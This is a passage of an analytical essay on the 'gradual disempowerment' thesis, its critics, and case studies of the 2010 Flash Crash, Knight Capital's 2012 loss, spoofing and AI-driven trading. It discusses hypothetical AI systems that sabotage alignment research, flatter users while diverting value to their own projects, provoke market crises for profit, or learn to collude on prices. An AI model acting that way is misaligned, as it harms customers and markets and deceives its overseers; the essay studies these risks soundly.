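| Revenue lost if companies earning a fifth of all profits leave | 6% | 19% |

Before the change, the health programme pays for itself: it adds 90 to wages, and the tax on those wages brings in 27. Afterwards it adds only 22.5 to wages and returns less than 7. The government can afford the programme more easily than before, since 20 is now about 3 per cent of its revenue instead of 8, but it no longer has a financial reason to pay for it. Voters would have to insist. Meanwhile the threat of a strike has almost vanished from the budget, while the threat of a large company moving abroad has tripled. (The strike figure counts only lost tax on wages. Before the change a strike would also have cut profits, so the workers' real loss of leverage is larger.)

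These results depend on the invented tax rates and on the assumption that the government cares only about its budget. Real governments have other motives, such as winning the votes of people who want clinics. Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that states could do without people to the extent the argument requires. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they deny that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area, would bring a truly post-human bureaucracy.

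AI might also strengthen citizens. In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page describes one scenario in which it does and another that resembles Orwell's *1984*. In the hopeful scenario, citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their earlier statements, work that now takes time and expertise. That would improve explicit alignment by making voters better informed, but it wouldn't restore the government's financial interest in their health.

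### Culture, and why one system may not rescue another

Until recently, people made and passed on nearly all culture. An ideology that harmed its followers tended to leave them poor or dead, which limited its spread. AI systems can now write songs and arguments, and keep people company. Ideas that harm people could survive in a culture that AI systems produce, because the systems don't suffer from them. Even critics of the paper have found this point persuasive.

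People could try to use one system to correct another. If AI took their jobs, for example, the state could tax the AI companies and send everyone a cheque. That would replace the lost wages, but people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them. Giving everyone shares in the companies instead would still leave them relying on courts and police to enforce their ownership. The companies could also spend part of their growing profits on lobbying against the tax and advertising to make it unpopular.

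The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that disinformation, falling wages, concentrated power and several other harms could together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. He claims only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to investigate, and compares his method to NASA's study of ways a mission could fail.

Interaction between the economy, politics and culture could also protect people. Many people now have money, votes and cultural influence, and each helps them defend the others. The conclusion that people will be disempowered therefore also depends on the assumption that AI will weaken all three at about the same time, faster than people can use one to restore another. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives reasons to expect this but does not estimate how strong the effect would be.

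### Misaligned AI, or power in fewer hands

Tom Davidson, who had earlier helped defend Christiano's scenario against Robin Hanson, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. He accepts that all of humanity could lose power even if researchers solve technical alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either of the other two outcomes.

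Davidson's main reason is that he finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would all lose power by competing with one another. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks a few dozen people control them. Like Shulman before him, he expects that honest AI advisers would warn these leaders in time, provided that researchers had solved alignment. The leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Ordinary citizens might well lose their influence, but in his view other people would then hold it.

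Davidson also thinks the problem can wait. A slow loss of influence gives people time to study it and respond, while a coup or an AI takeover may be irreversible by the time it is obvious. The paper's argument also seems to require AI systems to stay slightly misaligned for years. He expects companies to put millions of AI systems to work on alignment research during that time. Those systems would either mostly fix the misalignment or be so badly misaligned that they sabotaged the work, which is the older scenario of AI takeover.

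Kulveit replied in the comments that the first objection depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad, he thinks disempowerment could happen without misalignment and without power passing to a few people. If it means that a system does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that the argument requires misaligned AI. But by that definition, almost any bad future would count as a failure of alignment.

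Kulveit also rejected the idea of a few dozen people in control. He wrote that the person nominally in charge of a state or a large corporation is often closer to its servant. If the US government ran on AI systems loyal to the institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both citizens and the rest of the state to fight. He uses the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, to show how an office such as the king's can lose power and still exist. In the thirteenth century, the king had a large say in the customs duties its forerunners collected, and he could spend the money. Today's king has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent.

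Another commenter pointed out that English kings were forced to give up their power. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way after seeing what had happened to them and to Louis XVI of France. On this reading, the history supports the ordinary takeover story, in which a few violent cases persuade everyone else to surrender. The commenter allowed that some aristocrats had sincerely changed their minds after reading writers such as Voltaire, much as people might come to agree with AI systems that argued for more power. The British example therefore shows that a formal office can survive after losing its power, but it is poor evidence that the power can disappear without someone taking it.

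Another of the paper's co-authors suggested that leaders might fail to save themselves for a different reason, which is that they may choose not to. A ruler might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system take over the domain afterwards. Rivals would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. Leaders who did want to cooperate would still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair division. The co-author also expects safe systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones, so companies may sell unsafe systems even if they know how to build aligned ones.

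Davidson answered that this was also misalignment. He is right to classify it that way, but the remedy is different. If a company knows how to align a model but doesn't because customers prefer the faster product, the problem is closer to the one Critch describes, and further alignment research helps only by making the aligned version more competitive.

In the same post, Davidson tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms selling products based on their models. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. To compete, people deploy systems that give them a little of the value they produce and divert more than 99 per cent to worthless projects of the systems' own. Ideologies develop to excuse this. Those who still want the truth hold a shrinking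 share of the wealth, and others take their warnings as insults. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought cultural change on that scale unlikely.

He also questioned whether handing decisions to machines is bad in itself, since people are often selfish and incompetent and an aligned system might serve them better. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Someone who hires a good doctor similarly keeps control of their health without directing the treatment. But a patient can usually change doctors, and the dispute is partly about whether people could still replace AI systems after years of delegating to them.

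Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers much less comfort to someone who isn't a president or a major shareholder. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models the relationship mathematically. In its model, if AI remains a tool, the outcome depends on how much the people who control it care about everyone else. Legal protection doesn't remove the difficulty, because laws that protect people last only while the AI would lose a lot by breaking them, relative to what it can produce. Once people have lost their leverage, either another AI system that cares about them or a constraint built into the first one has to enforce those laws.

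### Why owners might lose their hold on capital

If machines do all the work, wages disappear and the income goes to whoever owns the machines. People own them now, so many economists would expect a very unequal society, but one that people still control.

Davidson argued that competition gives a firm no reason to let its AI systems own anything, since an owner can compete just as well by telling them to make as much money as possible. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could quickly make more of them. Wages might then fall until they barely covered the cost of the computers the systems ran on, leaving the systems nothing to save, and governments could tax whatever was left.

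The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. He compares human owners of capital to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics, so they were ideally placed to profit from factories and railways, which needed enormous investment. But within one or two centuries they had become a minor force.

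Millidge thinks three things caused this and could cause it again. First, the form of capital changed from farmland to factories, which had much higher returns, and it may change next to computing power or AI systems. Second, spreading money across the whole economy is hard, because a fund of established companies misses the new firms where most of the growth happens. Even today, an ordinary investor can't buy a piece of every start-up in Silicon Valley. Third, owners who rent out capital can't take everything the users produce unless they know exactly how much each user could pay. Medieval landlords came close, because a field's yield was predictable. Nobody can make that estimate in a fast-changing economy, so independent AI systems could keep some of the surplus and reinvest it.

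Some readers disputed the history, noting that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that the surviving titled families are a tiny fraction of the old landowning class. A more damaging reply was that modern owners might have well-aligned AI systems, while the aristocrats had no equivalent. Owning such systems would be as though a matching share of the industrialists and workers of 1800 had been devoted to enriching the aristocracy, in which case the nobles would not have fallen behind for lack of skill or information.

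The leakage argument also assumes that AI systems can keep money for themselves, which the law does not yet ordinarily recognise. Without that assumption, the surplus would go to other people, such as the founders of new firms, and wealth would again be concentrated among humans.

In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit identified a different weakness, that ownership depends on the state. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf added that workers who lose their savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. As wages disappear, people lose that protection against a government that stops enforcing property rights. The commenter also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson's side answered that the same rules would keep out most AI systems, so the rules favoured the few humans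 who could invest.

It is uncertain whether wages would disappear. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht discusses an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who predict that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that only a global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. He points out that such arguments depend heavily on separate assumptions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax.

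In a standard economic model, the effect of adding machines on labour's share of income depends on how easily they can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when replacement is easy. If K is the stock of machines and L the number of workers, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ). If labour starts with 60 per cent of income and the number of machines per worker grows a hundredfold, labour's share falls to about 13 per cent when σ is 2 and stays at 60 per cent when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, so that machines mostly need people to run them, it rises to about 99 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues in effect assume that σ is high, at least in the long run. That is reasonable if AI can eventually do every job, but estimates from earlier kinds of machinery can't confirm it.

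### Myerson on networkers and caretakers

Power could also become more concentrated simply because large organisations get cheaper to run. Myerson begins with a distinction from the covid-19 pandemic between "networkers", who could work from home over the internet, and "caretakers", who had to look after something in person. Networkers include many of the well-paid staff who help guide decisions in big organisations. They receive text, data and images, apply their experience, and send out more text, data and images. Companies can train an AI model to imitate this kind of pattern.

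Earlier inventions made human brains more useful, because motors replaced muscle and electricity carried information over long distances. In the twentieth century, a growing share of people found work processing information for large organisations. Myerson suggests that this educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse the trend by cutting the cost of administration, so that fewer people direct larger organisations.

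He fears this would damage political institutions unless societies strengthen those institutions' local foundations. In an earlier paper, *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*, Myerson (2024) argues that successful states depend on a working relationship between local and national politics. Communities and their leaders recognised property rights before states existed. A national government needs agents who expect it to reward them for putting the state above their local ties, but investment also needs people with local roots who trust the state to protect them. If remote systems replaced a region's managers and administrators, the region would presumably have fewer people with the standing to bargain with the national government.

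This argument does not depend on AI being misaligned or owning property, and it is consistent with Davidson's forecast that power would pass to a small group of people. It also provides a more specific cause for the loss of implicit alignment, which is that organisations stop needing the people who used to carry out their decisions. Myerson himself describes current predictions about AI's disruptive effects as informed speculation.

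### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and in a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, every feedback loop makes matters worse and people are nearly passive. He thinks a credible forecast has to include how societies react, since they notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means and organise.

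His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. His present-day examples are hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by feeding them bad data, and the 2023 Hollywood strike, in which writers demanded rules on the use of AI. Highly skilled workers may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and radicals who have lost their jobs or their independence.

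Countries would also differ. The European Union's labour protections and social insurance might soften the shock of lost jobs, and China's Communist Party could keep tighter control over how companies deploy AI, while American companies have more freedom. Jedlička therefore expects several diverging paths instead of one global decline. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the mere expectation of very advanced AI. A strong enough public reaction could stop such AI from arriving, making the prediction self-defeating.

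*Gradual Disempowerment* answers part of this objection by arguing that people may fail to coordinate because pressures in each system spill over into the others, and that automated security forces could suppress a revolt. Jedlička's own examples also give his objection only mixed support. The Luddites and the Swing rioters had little lasting effect, as he acknowledges. The screenwriters could win concessions because studios still needed them to write scripts. That dependence is a form of implicit alignment, which the paper argues will weaken. Resistance therefore seems much more likely to succeed early, while workers still have leverage, than after most of the jobs have gone.

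Still, the criticism makes a permanent, worldwide outcome harder to predict. A decline in one country might provoke a backlash in another that still had working unions and elections. Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely this is, and says he has not turned his mechanisms into a systematic way of building scenarios. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual account for a long time before an uprising interrupted them.

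### What researchers have measured

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future. No government yet gets most of its revenue from AI profits, and nobody has observed a society losing control of its institutions because AI replaced its people. Duvenaud's estimate of a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 is a personal judgement. However, several of the argument's premises can be tested now.

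Labour's share of income is the easiest to track. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in the non-farm business sector at about 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60 per cent in the paper, which covers a different part of the economy. The share was above 60 per cent for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Its decline fits the argument but gives it little support, because much of the fall took place in the 2000s, long before language models. To link a further fall to AI, economists would have to show that it is largest in the industries that adopted AI most heavily.

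Delegation is harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies, in which employees were moving into roles supervising AI. The article presents the broader loss of human influence as a prediction, not a finding of the study. Supervisors may have more power than before because they can direct several AI systems, or they may just approve what the AI produces, like the hospital's purchasing officer who signs the list. Job titles don't show which is happening, so researchers would need to know how often supervisors reject the AI's work and what happens when they do.

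*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of situational disempowerment, in which an assistant leaves someone with a distorted view of reality, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study connects these cases to gradual disempowerment through the labour market, where people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If such teams win business because they are faster, while their human members increasingly go along with outputs that don't reflect human values, important work could drift away from those values with a person still nominally in charge. The study did not measure this drift, which remains a hypothesis.

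There is no accepted measure of the overall process. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, and warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. It suggests following the same organisations over time, or using forecasters' statistical methods for detecting trends.

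Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and to look for thresholds beyond which the loss of influence becomes critical. A useful test would be to follow governments as the share of their revenue that comes from wages falls, and record whether policy still changes when voters want it to. If it did in many countries over many years, that would be strong evidence against the third claim.

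## Automated trading: the 2010 Flash Crash and the 2012 Knight Capital loss

Gradual disempowerment is still a forecast, but financial markets have already produced smaller and much faster failures in which an institution carried out a program's instructions. Exchanges keep detailed records of who traded what and when, so investigators can reconstruct these failures closely. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The programs at the centre of both events followed fixed rules written by people.

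### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The main account of the Flash Crash is a September 2010 joint report by the staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was then worth a little over $50,000. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because if the market falls, the gain on the contracts offsets the loss on the shares.

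Markets had been nervous all day. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) blamed worsening economic news from Europe and said that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to the staff report, the firm had previously taken more than five hours to sell the same number, using a mixture of manual trading and several programs.

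At first the market absorbed the sales. Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis as their price fell and sold shares or index funds to offset the purchases, which spread the selling to the stock market.

At about 2:41 the high-frequency traders began to sell what they had bought, and then to trade contracts rapidly among themselves. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in under 14 minutes, and the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

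At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard triggers when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise push the price beyond a set range, which was 6 index points for the E-mini. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it does each morning. Prices steadied, and the E-mini rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

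Individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. Many trading firms had paused their systems to check whether the prices were real, and small investors had standing instructions to sell if a share dropped below a certain level. Some of those sales met only placeholder quotes, the absurd prices that dealers post when they must quote but do not want to trade. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent between 2:46 and 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

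### Why the volume rule could feed on itself

Traders tie the speed of a sale to volume because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency traders generated much of the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. Volume was therefore a poor measure of how many people wanted to own the contracts, or in Christiano's terms, a proxy that no longer matched the goal.

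Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute. The program sells 900 in its first minute. Each contract may then change hands several times before someone keeps it, and each trade adds to the volume that sets the program's next target. If the program sells S contracts in one minute and each changes hands n times, including the program's own sale, it sells 900 + 0.09 × n × S the next minute.

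| Contracts the program sells (invented figures) | Each changes hands once | Five times | Fifteen times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Minute 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 2,115 |
| Minute 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 3,755 |
| Minute 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 5,970 |

In the first two columns, sales level off at about 989 and 1,636 contracts a minute. They grow without limit only if each contract changes hands more than about 11 times, since 1 divided by 0.09 is 11.1. So the rule became dangerous only in combination with other firms' programs, which the fund could not inspect.

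The real program could do damage without crossing that threshold because it also sold faster when other people panicked. Its rule tied its selling to trading volume, whatever the reason for the trading. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, which under that rule meant selling nearly eight times as fast. A price limit would have slowed the program as the market fell.

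### What the trade records show about fast traders

In a June 2010 survey, over 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers named excessive reliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading as a primary cause of the day's volatility. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this explanation with confidential records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They classed accounts that traded often but held small positions relative to their volume as intermediaries, and the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders.

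Those few accounts made up about 34 per cent of trading volume on the earlier days and 29 per cent on 6 May, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. The intermediaries could not absorb that many, so the price had to fall until other buyers stepped in.

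In a 2014 revision of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the Flash Crash but made it worse. These traders quickly take the last few contracts available at the best price, just before the price moves, then post new offers at the next price. On a calm day this speeds up a small price change by a few milliseconds, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining buyers sooner and leaves slower dealers with losses. Shortly before the trading pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further.

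In the version published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues are more cautious about causes. They report that the relation between fast traders' holdings and prices did not change during the crash, while that of the slower dealers did. The two versions are compatible, since ordinary behaviour can worsen an unusual situation. A monitor that looked for a change in how the fastest programs traded would therefore probably have raised no alarm.

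The fund's responsibility is also disputed. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, described the sale as genuine hedging and said its markets had worked properly all day. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it a less likely cause of the fall. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell at once at whatever price is available.

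### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, the American government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis alone from London, of spoofing (CFTC 2015). Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to make other traders misjudge supply or demand. The government alleged that his orders had also contributed to the imbalance behind the crash.

The CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes how Sarao's main program worked. It placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer, where buyers would not reach them, and moved them all within about half a second whenever the market moved. The orders looked like a mass of waiting sellers, so other traders and their programs lowered their prices, and Sarao could then buy cheaply. He wrote in an email to a programmer that he wanted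 to "spoof" the market down. Over several years the program placed 19,888 of these orders, of which only 90 were even partly filled, and earned him at least $9.7 million.

On 6 May it ran for more than four hours. According to Hedgeweek, the order found that his offers that day were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all visible sell orders. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall.

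Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He also admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May (CFTC, 2016). He had faced 22 charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his help in identifying other cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail.

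His admissions establish that he broke the law, but they are weak evidence about what caused the crash. The settlement barred him from publicly denying its findings, and the finding that he contributed to an imbalance does not show that prices would have held up without him.

In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined millisecond-level data on every displayed order, including those that never led to a trade. They found a heavy surplus of sell orders far from the current price, which fits Sarao's program. But on the days they sampled, imbalances at that depth had little or no relation to later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that he caused the crash and thought the nervous market and the fund's large sale were enough to explain it. They conceded that some programs may have searched for imbalances deep in the order book and driven other traders away when they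 found them, and that nobody outside the firms can check this. Overall, the staff report's explanation is better supported, with Sarao as at most a contributor.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The Knight loss is better understood than the Flash Crash because the fault lay inside one company. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. When a customer placed an order, an automated router split it into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the 2012 failure to a decision made nine years earlier.

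In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of the router, but left its code in place. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending more small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 they wrote new code, meant to replace Power Peg's, for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. To switch on the new code, they reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.

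Knight installed the new code in stages, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no one checked the work. As a result, the same flag had a different meaning on that server than on the other seven.

The first signs came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, about an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff the first of 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

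At 9:30 the eighth server began processing its portion of customers' orders. Without the counter, it did not detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. From 212 customer orders it produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

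Senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, gave no automatic warning and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router was still running. They thought the new code was to blame, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers started to run Power Peg too.

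Knight had received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether others could fail in a similar way.

### Where the objectives came from, and who could refuse

Knight's servers provided something close to a controlled experiment. The seven with new code handled the same kind of order correctly while the eighth did not, and removing the new code from the seven reproduced the fault. The source was therefore one of Knight's own instructions, which the firm had abandoned in 2003. Nobody had ever chosen the router's objective of trading without end.

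An operator's instruction, combined with the interaction of many systems, best explains the Flash Crash. The fund wanted a hedge. Its earlier sale of the same size did not cause a crash, and prices recovered after a five-second pause in trading although nobody had rewritten the programs. Both facts suggest that the crash depended on the conditions in which the programs interacted. It resembles what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, in which the steps continue whoever carries them out, but it lasted only minutes and a simple rule may have ended it.

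In both cases the instructions reached other people as orders and prices. A price does not show who is trading or why, which is usually an advantage. But traders who saw the E-mini fall could not tell whether a fund was hedging or there was bad news. They were free to refuse to buy, and many did, but each refusal left fewer buyers and made the fall steeper. An officer's refusal in the hospital example would have weakened the assistant's influence, but refusal can spread the damage in a market where everyone withdraws at once.

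In the Flash Crash, small investors with automatic sell instructions had agreed in advance to sell and had no time to reconsider. At Knight, the humans in the loop included senior people who saw the problem within minutes and had full authority to disconnect the router, but they lacked a procedure, a usable screen and an explanation of what they were looking at.

In both cases, the market turned simple instructions into outcomes that no one sought. Neither case amounts to an AI system steering a market. Such a system would adjust its actions to bring about a result, and the fund's program did not respond to results. The program also served the fund badly by selling billions of dollars of contracts at falling prices, and Knight's router nearly ruined the company.

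Sarao's program is the better example of pursuing a goal through an institution. Its orders could make money only if other people and their software reacted to them. The objective was Sarao's own, and he needed the program only to keep up with the market. A learning system told to maximise profit might discover the same method without anyone asking for it, and the objective would then come from training rather than from the operator.

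### Halts, limits and duties to test

The five-second pause impressed regulators because the fall ended immediately afterwards. Kirilenko and colleagues argued in 2014 for more use of short pauses, which they said stop traders from racing one another and make them submit their offers together in an auction. But the timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that as prices fell, reports of trades in a large index fund arrived later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and the recovery started right after. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary and said the pause might also have been necessary.

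Circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast, existed before 2010, but the market-wide one did not halt trading on 6 May. Within weeks the SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved 10 per cent in five minutes. A stricter system replaced these pauses from 2013. It blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. The whole market now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 per cent. Regulators also banned the placeholder quotes.

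Rules that halt trading have a mixed record. On 24 August 2015, a wave of selling at the opening set off more than 1,200 halts in individual shares and funds. Traders could not work out the value of funds that held the halted shares, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had halted trading on two of its first four days. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the limit locked them in. In March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States, the American market-wide breaker halted trading four times, as designed. Prices fell further after some of those halts because the bad news was real. A pause helps only when a price is mistaken, because it gives people time to discover the error.

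The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in November 2010, governs controls at individual firms, and most of it applied to Knight well before the 2012 loss. The rule requires a broker to have systems that block erroneous orders and any orders exceeding preset limits, and its chief executive must certify each year that those controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certification in March 2012, but because of a drafting error he didn't notice, it stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying. In its reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

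Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. In 2014 it required exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading venues to test their systems, but it left out ordinary brokers such as Knight. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs and to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

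In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and sent the rest to a program that would sell it over the day. The trader had dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Like Knight's 97 emails, the warnings did not stop the error. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and European markets dropped briefly. The hard limits blocked only part of the order, but they and the program's slow pace kept sales far below $444 billion.

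### AI trading agents and correlated behaviour

Central banks are now concerned that AI will make traders' decisions more alike. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, warned that firms relying on similar models or data could take increasingly similar positions and then all sell in the same crisis. The glove shortage had a similar cause, since forty hospitals had installed the same assistant.

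Similarity between funds' decisions can by itself greatly increase the swings in their combined trading. Suppose 40 funds each buy or sell a varying number of contracts an hour, with a typical swing (standard deviation) of 100. If their decisions are unrelated, most of the trades offset one another, and the typical combined swing is 100 × √40, or about 630 contracts. If the correlation between any two funds is 0.5, the combined swing is 100 × √(40 + 40 × 39 × 0.5), or about 2,860. No fund trades more than before, so a risk manager who examines any one of them will see no difference. But the combined swing is now close to the most contracts that the high-frequency traders held at any time in May 2010.

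The committee also raised a possibility closer to an AI system steering a market. A model might learn that it earns more in a crisis, and act to make one more likely. This would be Sarao's strategy on a larger scale and without his intent, and a ban on spoofing is hard to apply to it because the offence depends on what a trader intended. The committee presented it as a risk, not as something that it had observed. (In simulations, learning algorithms have also restrained their trading in ways that keep profits high, which is a problem of competition more than of stability.)

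Regulators have little data to judge how close any of this is. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, reported in October 2025 that most of them were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's regulators for waiting to see what happened, and asked for stress tests that simulate a market shock set off by AI. Such a test would have to run many firms' systems together, because the fund's selling program would probably have passed a test on its own, even though Knight's router could have failed one.

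## Pricing and trading software that learns not to compete

When pricing software learns to stop competing, its owner earns more and so has good reason to leave it running, unlike Knight Capital, whose router was losing the firm money. Customers pay more, but they see only the price, not how it was set.

Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. People find this hard to sustain, especially in groups of more than two. Learning programs may sustain it more easily, even if the firms that installed them asked only for profit.

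### How a program can learn not to undercut

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a table estimating how much profit, now and later, each action will bring in each situation. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each action, it shifts that action's estimate part of the way towards the profit it just earned plus the discounted value of the best next action.

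Suppose two shops can each charge a high or a low price. The table gives one shop's profit per period, in invented figures.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges high | 10 | 1 |
| Shop charges low | 14 | 4 |

If the shops competed only once, each would earn more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charged. So both would charge it and earn 4 each, which is the competitive outcome.

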